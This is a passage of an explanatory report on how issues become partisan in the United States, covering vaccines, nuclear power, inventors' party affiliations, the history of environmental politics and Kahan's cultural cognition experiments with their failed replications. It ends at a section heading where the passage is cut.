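Polls show that nuclear power has become more popular in both parties, with only one sign that the gap between them is narrowing. The gap is small mainly by comparison with those on other energy sources, such as offshore drilling, on which the parties were 52 points apart in Pew's 2025 survey. Men and women were further apart on nuclear power than the parties were, with 74% of men and 44% of women in favour of more plants.

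### A Republican president's vaccine

Party supporters often follow an elite cue, a signal from a politician, commentator or party about which side to take. The partisan divide over Covid-19 vaccines is hard to explain this way. Donald Trump's administration funded their development in 2020, and he repeatedly promised that one would be ready soon, so one would expect Republicans to have been more enthusiastic than Democrats.

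Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats about a Covid-19 vaccine from the start. *COVID-19 and vaccine hesitancy* tracked Americans' attitudes from March to August 2020. In the first survey, Democrats averaged 5.39 and Republicans 4.57 on a seven-point scale of attitudes to a future vaccine. Republicans also viewed vaccination in general less favorably, and their attitudes to a Covid-19 vaccine worsened over the following months while those of Democrats held steady.

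Democrats became more reluctant to take a COVID-19 vaccine during 2020, but so did Republicans. Between May and September, the share who said they would get vaccinated fell from 79% to 58% among Democrats and from 65% to 44% among Republicans, according to Pew surveys reported by the television station KOAA. The gap was 14 points both times. In Pew's September survey, 86% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans worried more that the approval process would move too fast than too slow. According to The Hill's *Fewer Americans say they would take a COVID-19 vaccine*, Democrats also feared that Trump would interfere in the decision.

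The division grew after Joe Biden became president in January 2021. *Politics in Public Health* found that states that had voted more heavily for Trump already had higher rates of vaccine refusal, and that the coefficient linking the two rose from 0.15 to 0.21 in the month after the inauguration. The vaccines were also becoming more widely available then, so the change of president may not be the only cause. By January 2026, 79% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans were confident that Covid-19 vaccines are safe for children, according to KFF's poll. This 51-point gap is much larger than the earlier 14-point gap, but the two are not directly comparable because the earlier one concerned adults' own vaccination plans.

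Republicans had reasons to ignore Trump's endorsement of COVID-19 vaccines. They had seen the virus as less of a threat than Democrats did since early in the pandemic, and in 2021 a Democratic president tried to make vaccination compulsory for many workers. Trump could not easily change their minds. In August 2021, a crowd of his supporters in Alabama booed him when he recommended vaccination.

Distrust has spread to some vaccines more than others. In a Pew survey reported by The 19th (2025), 45% of Republican parents and 71% of Democratic parents were highly confident that childhood vaccines work. But in a KFF survey, at least eight in ten supporters of each party were confident that the polio vaccine and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine are safe.

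### Inventors divide by party too

Party differences also appear among inventors. *Polarized Technologies* (Dossi and Morando, 2026) matched US patents granted between 2001 and 2023 to voter records in Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania. People in these states must register with a party to vote in its primary, so the records show many inventors' affiliations. The matched data cover about 100,000 inventors and 53% of the patents.

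Democrats were 31% more likely than Republicans to patent technologies that reduce climate change and 35% more likely to patent ones for women's reproductive health, but 39% less likely to patent weapons. Employers do not seem to explain these differences, because the pattern also appears within the same organisation and among inventors working alone. It also holds for people who registered with their party by the age of 21, so their inventions probably did not determine their politics.

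The differences have grown. By 2015, among inventors new to these fields, Democrats were 47% more likely than Republicans to patent green technologies and 63% more likely to patent technologies for women's health. Inventors also tend to build on work that fits their party's views. Democrats were 13% more likely to cite green patents and 27% less likely to cite weapons patents.

Dossi and Morando chose these three fields because the public was already divided over them, so their study cannot show whether inventors of batteries or food packaging also sort by party. It does suggest how a division might sustain itself. If fewer Republicans work on green technology, Republican voters have fewer experts from their own party to consult about it.

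### What the divided cases have in common

The technologies that split American parties were all connected to older disputes. The HPV vaccine raised questions about sex and parental authority, nuclear power involved the conflict between industry and environmentalists, and Covid-19 vaccines became part of an argument about government power. In each case, prominent figures or organisations from opposing camps also publicly took opposite sides. The conflict over both vaccines grew when officials proposed making them compulsory. X-rays reached people through doctors, and nanotechnology through shops, without such a public fight.

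Each of these patterns has exceptions. In the United States, GM food drew well-funded campaigners and had an obvious corporate villain in the seed company Monsanto, but the parties did not divide over it. Voters still differ over nuclear power, although leaders of both parties support it. Health boards required hepatitis B vaccination for school without a partisan fight.

As with the economic explanation, predictions are a better test than patterns found afterwards, and their record is mixed. Public health experts warned in 2006 and 2007 that the way Merck was introducing Gardasil would cause a political conflict, and they were right. In 2012 Kahan's group saw similar dangers in the campaign to label GM foods, but two years later his survey found almost no relationship between Americans' politics and their fear of these foods.

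## How did environmental policy become a party issue in the United States?

In 1990, more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans thought the United States spent too little on protecting the environment. By March 2026, 87% of Democrats but only 31% of Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little about climate change (Kennedy and Pula, 2026, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*). People who work on AI often cite this history as a warning that a party can stop supporting a cause it once shared.

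### What the polls show

The longest record comes from the General Social Survey, an academic poll that has asked about environmental spending since 1973. Jeffrey Heninger describes the trend in AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*. In the mid-to-late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say the government spent too little on the environment. Support for more spending rose in both parties during the 1980s, but faster among Republicans, and the gap had closed by the end of the decade. Democratic support then stayed roughly level for 20 years while Republican support fell sharply.

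The Society Pages (2014), summarising the study that Heninger's early figures come from, instead describes a gap that held steady from 1974 to 1990 and then grew. The difference matters because a gap that closed completely would make the later division look much less inevitable.

Gallup has asked since 1997 when the effects of global warming will begin. The table shows the share of each party's supporters who said they had already begun. The figures up to 2016 come from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), and those for 2026 come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*.

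| | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 points |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | 34 points |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points |

On climate change, Democrats moved further than Republicans did. The usual account, in which Republicans abandoned a position that Democrats kept, fits spending better. Other environmental subjects divide the parties less. In *A Cooling Climate for Change*, Guber (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that the gap between the parties in concern about the quality of the environment was similar to the one on illegal immigration. The gap on global warming was about twice as large.

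Members of Congress began to divide earlier. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol 2018) measures this division using scores from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that rates members from 0 (always voted against its position) to 100 (always voted with it). In 1969–70 Democrats already scored higher on average than Republicans, but most members had mixed records. The influence of party has grown since the late 1970s, and by 2015–16 most members scored near 0 or 100.

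### From the ozone treaty to Kyoto

Republican presidents once played a large part in environmental policy. Richard Nixon proposed the Environmental Protection Agency and signed the Endangered Species Act. But Ronald Reagan sided with western campaigners who wanted to develop federal land, and he abandoned his predecessor's plans for an acid rain treaty with Canada. *From Anti-Government to Anti-Science* (Oreskes and Conway, 2022) reports that in 1984 his science adviser told the lead author of a scientific review to make the evidence on acid rain look less certain.

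Yet Reagan also backed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, although some of his advisers disputed the science. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in 1988. His Republican successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to ban the chemicals and championed a 1990 law that cut acid rain by letting power companies trade permits to pollute. In 1992 the Senate approved the United Nations' framework treaty on climate change without recording individual votes.

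By then, climate change had become closely associated with Al Gore, a Democrat who had studied under an early climate researcher and led congressional hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate science. After the drought of 1988, environmental groups made global warming one of their main causes, partly because it connected their separate campaigns on forests, energy and air pollution. Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate in 1992.

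In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed taxing energy by its heat content, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). The tax was a poor climate measure because it was based on energy rather than carbon. It would have applied to nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit almost no carbon dioxide, but not to wind, solar or geothermal power. The administration exempted particular industries to win support, which encouraged others to ask for exemptions. Congress eventually passed a much weaker fuel tax instead.

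Republicans won the House of Representatives in 1994 for the first time in 40 years. Supporting the energy tax had hurt some Democrats, but gun control and Newt Gingrich's decision to run a national campaign also contributed to the party's losses. Republicans then began inviting about as many sceptics as mainstream climate scientists to congressional hearings on climate change.

Three years later, before the climate conference in Kyoto, the Senate voted unanimously against joining any treaty that limited emissions in rich countries but not in developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol set limits of this kind. Gore had flown in on the last day to rescue the negotiations, and the administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to ratify it. The White House had campaigned for a treaty at home, and conservative think tanks had campaigned against one. Surveys before and after these campaigns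 found the same overall level of support for action, but strong Democrats had moved towards Clinton's position and strong Republicans away from it, much like the hypothetical voters who swapped sides on brain implants.

### Did environmentalists choose the wrong allies?

In *Environmentalism's Partisanship* (2024), Heninger blames the split on decisions by particular people. He argues that climate scientists and environmentalists sought alliances with Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s but neglected Republicans, who were still receptive. In his view, this neglect and the flawed proposals of the 1990s let fossil-fuel companies ally with Republicans. Heninger thinks the companies behaved worse than the activists, but he focuses on the activists because he wanted lessons for AI safety campaigners, who can change only their own conduct.

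Conservatives seem to have been undecided about global warming for a time. The Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, published its first sceptical work on the subject in 1991, but most similar organisations had no public position until about 1996. Belief in small government alone cannot explain the change, since Republicans already held that belief when they approved the Montreal Protocol.

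One critic of Heninger's report accepts that Clinton and Gore may deserve some blame but finds little evidence against the environmental movement. The report doesn't specify what activists should have done differently or show that it would have worked. The critic also thinks the report doesn't support the claim that activists dealt only with Democrats. It relies largely on ruling out other explanations, which is a weak method when several causes may have worked together. It also leaves unclear why Gore's hearings didn't divide the parties in the 1980s.

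Heninger answered a similar objection by saying that other countries, and the United States in the 1980s, help to show what was possible even though they are not true counterfactuals. He still thinks the movement could have found allies in both parties. His answer is a reasonable defence of the claim that agreement was possible, but it doesn't show that activists wasted the chance to reach it.

Some activists did work with conservatives. One former environmental lobbyist recalls cooperating closely in the 1990s with the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute and other groups on the right, until it was doing too much damage to each side's reputation, fundraising and access. In 2009 and 2010, an alliance of companies and environmental groups called USCAP tried something more ambitious. It promoted a "cap-and-trade" law, which would have limited total emissions and let firms trade permits.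 USCAP expected its business members to deliver crucial Republican votes, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation*, but the plan failed. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol concluded that deals between insiders could not work while the right of the party was pressing Republicans never to compromise. By 2010, the parties had been moving apart for almost 20 years, so this failure is weak evidence of what Republicans would have accepted in 1991.

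Karol's research supports Heninger's claim that environmentalists allied with Democrats, but dates the alliance earlier. In 1976, the League of Conservation Voters called Jimmy Carter "outstanding" and his Republican opponent "hopeless." It formally endorsed Carter in 1980 because it felt threatened by Reagan, and the Sierra Club endorsed the Democratic candidate in 1984. Environmentalists were therefore reacting to Republican policy as well as neglecting Republican politicians. Much of this happened before the period when Heninger thinks they missed their chance.

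### Industry campaigns and distrust of government

Oreskes and Conway look much further back, to business campaigns against regulation. In the 1920s, electricity companies feared that the government would enter their market, so they paid academics to rewrite textbooks in favour of private enterprise. The National Association of Manufacturers later ran a similar campaign against Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, spending more than $793,000 in 1937, over half its income. The association told Americans that losing economic freedom would mean losing political freedom too. Reagan, originally a New Deal Democrat, adopted these ideas in the 1950s while working as a spokesman for General Electric.

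On this account, Republicans opposed regulation before they distrusted scientists. When scientists found that acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming called for regulation, many conservatives disputed the findings. Fossil-fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 and spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations before it disbanded in 2001. Industry money also helped conservative think tanks publish work claiming that the evidence for warming was uncertain and that action would damage the economy.

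Dunlap and colleagues describe a second wave after Barack Obama's election in 2008. Conservative donors, including the oil and chemicals billionaires Charles and David Koch, funded groups in the Tea Party, a protest movement against Obama's policies. These groups directed some of the movement's anger at climate legislation. In 2009 the share of people who thought the news exaggerated global warming rose noticeably in both parties, and in 2014 it reached 70% among Republicans and 17% among Democrats.

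Surveys of trust in science broadly fit the order of events that Oreskes and Conway propose. Liberals and conservatives had about the same confidence in the scientific community in 1974. The gap averaged 14 points in the 2000s and was 34 points in 2021, though a change in the survey's method makes the last figure hard to compare. Republicans' confidence fell below Democrats' only between 2000 and 2008, well after Republicans had begun to turn against environmental spending. So distrust of science looks more like a consequence of the environmental conflict than its original cause. Hostility to government fits the dates less well, because Republican support for environmental spending was rising while Reagan was telling voters that government was the problem.

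The effect of industry campaigns is also hard to separate from that of Democrats' own advocacy. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) compared a measure of climate scepticism, built from nearly 200 polls taken between 1986 and 2014, with what party leaders were saying in the news. According to Big Think, scepticism among Republicans rose after Democratic politicians spoke up more for climate science, whereas changes in opinion did not predict what the politicians said later. An experiment with nearly 3,000 adults had similar results. If this is right, Gore's statements could have made Republicans more sceptical even when he described the science accurately.

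In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) also found that political messages mattered. Among conservatives, following the news was perhaps the best predictor of doubt about climate change, but it had no influence on doubt about evolution. This makes it unlikely that conservatives simply reject science whenever it conflicts with their beliefs. The finding doesn't show who persuaded them, since the same news programme might feature both Gore and a sceptic from a think tank.

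### Was a clash over fossil fuels bound to divide the parties?

The split might have happened even with better allies and less propaganda. Cutting emissions means burning less coal, oil and gas, and both environmentalists and the companies selling these fuels were powerful enough to win a party's support. The timing is consistent with this explanation, because the energy tax and Kyoto were among the first proposals that seriously threatened the companies' profits. The Montreal Protocol had required much smaller economic changes, since replacing the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans is far easier than replacing coal and oil.

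Political donations give this view some support. In 1990, when Democrats controlled both houses of Congress and most industries had good reason to court them, oil and gas donors gave 62% of their money to Republicans and coal donors gave 59%. Commercial banks gave slightly more to Democrats. Karol found that energy companies have since moved overwhelmingly to the Republican side. Because the companies already leaned towards Republicans before the energy tax, environmentalists' later mistakes are less likely to have driven them there.

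Karol thinks the donors, activists and primary voters on whom each party depends explain the split better than the industries in politicians' own districts do. In 1971–72, energy and mining employed a slightly larger share of people in the places that Democrats represented. By 2015–16, the share was three times as large in Republican constituencies as in Democratic ones. But Karol compared senators in states that had elected one from each party, and found that they moved apart about as much as the Senate as a whole, even though each pair represented the same voters and industries.

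Other countries provide a rough test, because most of them also burn fossil fuels. In a 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies, which Heninger relies on, the left and right did not differ significantly in seven countries, including Britain, France, Spain and South Korea. The gap between left and right in the United States was almost twice as large as in any other country. France and South Korea are useful comparisons because their parties fight bitterly over other subjects.

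A longer study is less encouraging. Caldwell, Cohen and Vivyan (2024), in *Long-run trends in partisan polarization of climate policy-relevant attitudes across countries*, used surveys from 36 countries between 1993 and 2020. For each country and year, they calculated how much of the variation in people's answers could be explained by the party they supported, a method that works for any number of parties. Concern about climate change became more closely tied to party in 14 countries, including Britain, France and Spain. It stayed only weakly tied to party in the other 22, many of them in central and eastern Europe or outside the West.

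The two studies addressed different questions, and Pew's comparison of left with right can miss some party divisions. In much of western Europe, Caldwell and colleagues found that supporters of green and right-wing populist parties account for most of the growing division. In the United States, the division is between the two main parties. Free-market beliefs became better predictors of Americans' climate views at about the same rate as party did, but this happened in few other countries.

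American decisions such as the energy tax can hardly explain why Finland and Australia also polarised, so Heninger probably gives individual choices too much weight. The 22 countries with little division are evidence that polarisation was not inevitable, but weaker evidence than they seem, because some of their governments may never have proposed climate policies costly enough to provoke a fight. The most plausible explanation is that conflict over fossil fuels made some division likely in rich democracies, while American politicians, companies and campaigners made it unusually large and turned it into a division between the two main parties.

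### Did party division harm climate policy?

Heninger concludes that partisanship won environmentalists no extra public support and made them less effective. Overall support for environmental spending fell after 1990, and Gallup's measures of opinion on global warming were roughly flat between 2001 and 2021. By his count, Congress passed far more major environmental laws and amendments from the 1960s to the 1980s than in later decades. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but it never ratified four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Presidents can act without the Senate, but their successors can undo what they did. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again.

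Some of this decline might have happened anyway, because Congress needed to create the basic laws on clean air and water only once. Heninger tried to allow for this by counting amendments. Public opinion has also changed since he wrote. In Gallup's March 2026 poll, 44% of Americans worried a great deal about global warming, close to the highest figure since 1989. Only 6% of Republicans did, a record low, so concern has grown among other Americans despite the partisan division.

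It has not prevented large climate laws either. The 2009 economic stimulus, which only three Republicans in Congress supported, put $90 billion into renewable energy. In August 2022, Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act without any Republican votes. It created or expanded 20 tax credits for clean energy and efficiency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). *Impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act and One Big Beautiful Bill Act* reports that researchers expected the 2022 law to make the cut in American emissions by 2035 roughly twice as large as it would have been without the law.

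In July 2025 Republicans passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, again without any Democratic votes. It cancelled most of the 2022 law's grants and loans and ended its subsidies for buyers of electric cars. New wind and solar plants could claim the main tax credits only if construction began before July 5, 2026, or if they started producing power before 2028. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Where America's Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand* (2026), companies cancelled $57 billion of planned clean-energy investment in 2025, equal to 41% of what they announced that year, compared with 5% in 2023.

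| Forecast for 2035 | Cut from 2005 emissions under the 2022 law | Cut after the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton University | 40–44% | 25% |
| Rhodium Group | 41% | 32% |
| Energy Innovation | 45% | 41% |

The three forecasts differ on how much the repeal matters, but all still show emissions falling. For electricity alone, the model in Bermel (2026), *Glass Half Full*, gives a fairly optimistic forecast. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy, it shows 74% of the new clean generating capacity expected by 2035 still being built and 67% of the expected cuts in power-station emissions still happening. Axios' *"Glass half full" on carbon cuts despite IRA losses* (2026) reports that the model also shows fossil-fuel generation 19% higher than it would have been without the repeal.

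One party can pass a major climate law alone, and its opponents may be unable to repeal all of it. That is some evidence against Heninger, but it doesn't show that division helped. Democrats acted alone in 2022 because they had little chance of winning Republican votes, and investors then had to plan around the next election. The 1990 acid-rain law and the Montreal Protocol, which both had broad support, never faced a comparable repeal.

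Republicans in Congress also helped determine which of the 2022 tax credits survived in 2025. Early proposals would have abolished them all, but Republicans fought to keep many. Nuclear and geothermal plants can still claim full credits if construction begins before 2033. Congress also widened a credit meant for makers of clean-energy parts so that producers of the coal used in steelmaking could claim it.

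## How does a question of fact become a badge of group loyalty?

Hardly anyone who argues about global warming has examined the measurements. People rely on others to tell them what scientists have found, so a dispute over facts is partly a dispute over whom to trust. The best-known explanation of how that trust follows group lines is Dan Kahan's theory of cultural cognition, the tendency to interpret evidence about a disputed risk in a way that fits the prevailing view in one's own group.

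### Why a mistaken belief can pay

Suppose the right climate policy would be worth $10,000 over her lifetime to a vet in a ranching town, and her opinion has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding it. Being right about the climate is then worth a tenth of a cent to her. But if her clients think that only people who look down on ranchers worry about global warming, she could lose friends and business by saying that she does. She is therefore better off sharing her neighbours' view, whether or not it is true.

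*Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus* (Kahan, Jamieson et al., 2017) makes this argument about societal risks in general. If everyone follows the same incentive, the country may adopt a bad policy that hurts the vet along with everyone else.

This explains why the vet might keep quiet, but not why she would change her mind. Kahan says people find it uncomfortable to believe that something they admire does harm. They also respond, without noticing, to the tone of an argument and the apparent values of the person making it. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, he treats political outlook as a rough indicator of the smaller groups people belong to. He doesn't think many people define themselves by ideology.

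The incentive looks weaker for vaccines, because a parent's opinion of the HPV vaccine may decide whether her daughter gets cancer, even though it will not change national policy. Parents divided over it anyway, perhaps because any cancer would be decades away while a neighbour's disapproval is immediate, or because they carried over habits from other issues. Neither explanation is part of the basic argument, which fits climate change and nuclear waste better.

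### Why the same habit usually produces agreement

Following one's group is normally a good way to find out what is true. Nobody can check more than a small part of the science they rely on, so people learn, mostly from those around them, to recognise who knows what they are talking about. A rancher and a professor may have no friends in common, but each knows people who took antibiotics for pneumonia and got better. Kahan argues that a group that regularly misled its members about such things would not last long. Most groups therefore end up trusting much the same experts, and they do not fight over every risk.

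On this account, the habit produces conflict only when a position on the risk becomes tied to a group's standing. Kahan and his colleagues blame "antagonistic memes", catchy and contemptuous arguments that members of one group use to stigmatise another. During the dispute over the HPV vaccine, liberal commentators called Republicans morons who valued girls' virginity above their lives, while a conservative commentator accused the vaccine's supporters of using teenage girls as lab rats. After enough of this, accepting the other side's facts feels like accepting its insults, and people who want to stay in good standing with their group must take a side on a medical question.

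To test the theory, researchers need a measure of people's groups that does not include their opinions on risk. Kahan uses two scales based on the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas. One runs from hierarchy to equality and includes questions such as whether society has become "too soft and feminine". The other runs from individualism to communitarianism and covers how far government should limit people's choices for the common good. "Hierarchical individualists" respect traditional authority and free markets, and tend to dismiss environmental risks. "Egalitarian communitarians" are suspicious of both and tend to take those risks seriously. The two types resemble the American right and left but are not the same as Republicans and Democrats.

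### The HPV vaccine experiment

*Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with 1,538 American adults, run in 2007 while state legislatures were debating whether schools should require the vaccine. The researchers combined seven questions about the vaccine into a four-point scale, with higher scores meaning that a person saw more risk and less benefit.

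One group of 254 people answered after learning only that experts disagreed. Another 252 first read one short argument for vaccinating all girls and one against. The remaining 1,032 read the same two arguments under photographs of two fictional professors, each with a list of his books. The professor whose list included *The War on American Manhood* was meant to look like a hierarchical individualist, and the one whose list included *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia* like an egalitarian communitarian. The researchers matched professors to arguments at random.

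| What people read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no named expert | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Experts on the sides one would expect | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Experts on the opposite sides | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Both experts equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

Reading balanced arguments more than tripled the gap. Both types became more worried about the vaccine, but hierarchical individualists became much more so. When each type heard its usual position from an expert who shared its values, the gap grew to 0.83. When the experts swapped sides, the gap shrank to what it had been before anyone read an argument.

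The figures in the table are estimates from statistical models for a representative member of each type. The rows with experts on the expected and opposite sides describe extreme cases, in which one expert's values are as close as possible to the reader's and the other's are as distant as possible. Values and closeness to the experts together explained only 7% of the variation in people's answers, so most disagreement about the vaccine had other sources.

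Kahan and his colleagues advise against recruiting experts to take surprising positions, because people who suspect manipulation may trust the message less. They prefer a debate with people of varied values on both sides. Their figures give this idea modest support, since a gap of 0.50 is well below 0.83 but close to the 0.57 found when the arguments had no named author. Mixed panels may keep experts from widening a division but do little to close it.

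### The Zika experiment

Because many Americans already had views on the HPV vaccine in 2007, Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues chose Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects, for a cleaner test. Polls in early 2016 showed no meaningful political or religious division over Zika, but campaigners had begun connecting it to their own causes. One anti-immigration commentator, for example, called the virus the latest undocumented immigrant to reach the country.

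In April and May 2016, 2,400 American adults each read one of three news stories about Zika. All three gave the same accurate health information. The first had a plain public-health headline, the second opened with an environmental group's warning that global warming could spread the virus, and the third opened with an anti-immigration group's warning that immigrants could spread it. The researchers then asked people how dangerous they thought Zika was and how worried they were that it would reach their area, and combined the answers into one measure of concern.

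Among readers of the plain story, egalitarian communitarians were more concerned than hierarchical individualists by 0.45 standard deviations. The global-warming story widened the gap to 0.75, entirely because hierarchical individualists became less concerned. The immigration story raised hierarchical individualists' concern and lowered that of egalitarian communitarians, which left hierarchical individualists more concerned by about 0.2.

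The reversal is the strongest evidence for the theory, because it suggests that nothing about the virus itself made it a left-wing or right-wing worry. However, the stories had no effect on support for measures against Zika, such as funding a vaccine. Kahan and colleagues think this is because nearly everyone already supported such measures and because people read only one article. The pattern also did not appear when they sorted people politically from left to right, so the experiment shows a new risk dividing Americans by cultural values but not by party.

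Talk about politics may also reduce support for a technology without dividing anyone. In survey experiments on nuclear power, Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook found that telling people the science had become politicised lowered their support for the technology and made favourable scientific evidence less persuasive. People who can't tell whom to believe seem to prefer leaving things as they are. A journalist who warns that a technology is becoming politicised could therefore make the public warier of it, even if the warning is fair.

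### Disliking the remedy and doubting the problem

Sometimes the proposed solution to a problem threatens a group. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) argued that people deny a problem when they dislike the proposed solution. In one of their experiments, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then read about a policy response. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), 55% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much when the response relied on the free market, for example through new green technology, but only 22% did when it relied on a carbon tax or other regulation. The type of response made no difference to Democrats.

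Liberals reacted similarly when the proposed answer to violent break-ins was looser gun laws: supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen. These experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each, so the 33-point difference among Republicans may be far from the true size of the effect. The direction of the effect fits the history of environmental policy, in which Republicans accepted the science of the ozone layer when the remedy was cheap, and disputed global warming once the remedies included an energy tax.

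A larger experiment found a smaller effect. In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues had about 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in England, judge a scientific article with alarming findings about carbon dioxide. Beforehand, one group read that scientists wanted stricter limits on emissions, and another read that scientists wanted more investment in geoengineering, meaning large technical interventions such as spraying clouds to reflect sunlight. A control group read about a local dispute over traffic lights.

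People who had read about geoengineering were less divided over whether the article was sound than people who had read about emission limits. Hierarchical individualists found it more convincing, by 0.17 on the researchers' scale, and egalitarian communitarians found it less convincing, by 0.20. So the gap narrowed partly because the article lost some credibility with people who would normally have believed it. The geoengineering group was no less divided than the control group, and the gap in concern about climate change itself did not differ significantly between the three groups. Proposing a remedy that sceptics found congenial seems to have avoided adding to the existing division, but not to have reduced it.

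Both studies also gave people one proposal at a time. Outside the laboratory, a Republican who hears about green technology will soon hear from someone who says it is a waste of money. Issues in Science and Technology's *Sciences, Publics, Politics* describes the lack of opposing messages as a main weakness of most such experiments, which probably overestimate how much a message changes people's attitudes.

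### Do better reasoners polarise more?

Kahan claims that skill at reasoning makes the problem worse, because it helps people find reasons to believe what suits their group. The main evidence came from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, by Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues, who tested whether people could interpret a small table of results.

*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* illustrates the task with invented figures. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Many people compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the cities with gun control did better.

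When the table described a treatment for skin rashes, people who were good with numbers did much better than people who were not. When the same figures described a ban on guns, people's answers divided along political lines, most sharply among those who were best with numbers. The Zika experiment had a similar result. People of average scientific understanding were only 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to accept certain false statements about the virus when alarm suited their group's outlook. For people one standard deviation above average, the difference was 21 to 27 points.

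Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this:

- Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 western Europeans a version about immigration. Their answers were biased towards their own outlook, but people who were good with numbers were no more polarised than the rest.
- Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, covered five contentious issues with a large, nationally representative American sample. People who were better with numbers read the table more accurately whether or not they liked the result.
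- *Motivated reasoning about climate change* reports that people judged invented studies in line with their attitudes, and that numerical skill did not significantly change this bias. The statistics were too inconclusive to rule out an effect.

*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists further failures to reproduce the effect, including *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), for which the researchers fixed their methods in advance. Kahan's side has contested some of these results. When Ballarini and Sloman announced in 2017 that they had failed to reproduce the effect, a guest post published by the Cultural Cognition Project (2017) disputed whether their study was a convincing replication. That objection was reasonable for one study, but it is much harder to maintain against Stagnaro and colleagues, who used a better sample and covered five issues. Kahan's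 claim now looks wrong or at best unreliable.

Surveys still show that opposing partisans with the most sophisticated reasoning often disagree the most about facts. The failed replications cast doubt only on Kahan's explanation for this pattern. Another possible explanation is that sophisticated people follow politics more closely and know better what their side believes.

### Could different starting beliefs explain the results?

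Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. In many experiments, researchers show people the same study with different conclusions, or the same message from different parties, and treat any difference in their reactions as a sign of group loyalty. But changing the conclusion or the messenger also changes how believable the information is given a person's prior beliefs, so reactions could differ without group loyalty. *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021) applies the same criticism to the experiments on better reasoners.

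The problem is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose two people read a study which finds that delivery drones are safe. Both assume that half of such studies are sound and always right, while the other half are no better than a coin toss. If a reader starts with probability p that drones are safe, the rules of probability give

chance that the study is sound = p / (p + 0.5)

A reader who was 80% sure that drones are safe should now think there is a 62% chance that the study is sound, while a reader who was 20% sure should think the chance is 29%. They disagree about the study's quality even though both have reasoned correctly and neither cares what their friends think.

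Such differences could arise because supporters of different parties hear different things. In *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) compared three culturally similar countries facing the same disease and suggested that Americans' greater polarisation may come from the different news sources they trust. If so, the vet in the ranching town shares her neighbours' beliefs because she has heard the same reports, not because she fears losing clients.

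The objection weakens some of the evidence for cultural cognition more than the rest. In the HPV experiment, people who think experts with their own values are usually right had an honest reason to believe those experts. The Zika result is harder to explain this way, because the researchers assigned the stories at random and the health information was the same in each. Someone who doubts global warming has good reason to reject a claim that it will spread Zika, but rejecting the claim should leave him as worried about Zika as people who never read it. Hierarchical individualists who read the claim were less worried than people who hadn't. Perhaps it made them distrust the whole article, including the health information. Solution aversion is also harder to explain this way, because a carbon tax is not evidence about future temperatures, although it may hint at the forecaster's politics.

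Prior beliefs do not seem to explain all of the bias. Stagnaro and colleagues found that people read the table more accurately when the result suited their politics, even after the researchers controlled for prior beliefs. A questionnaire can't measure those beliefs perfectly, so they may still account for some of the remaining bias. But people only had to say what the figures showed, and the correct answer did not depend on what they believed about guns.

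The evidence therefore supports a more modest theory than Kahan's. People read evidence in ways that favour their side, and connecting a new risk to an existing dispute can change who worries about it. But nobody has shown that fear of losing friends is the main cause, and neither the HPV nor the Zika experiment measured it.

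## Is it chance which party takes which side?

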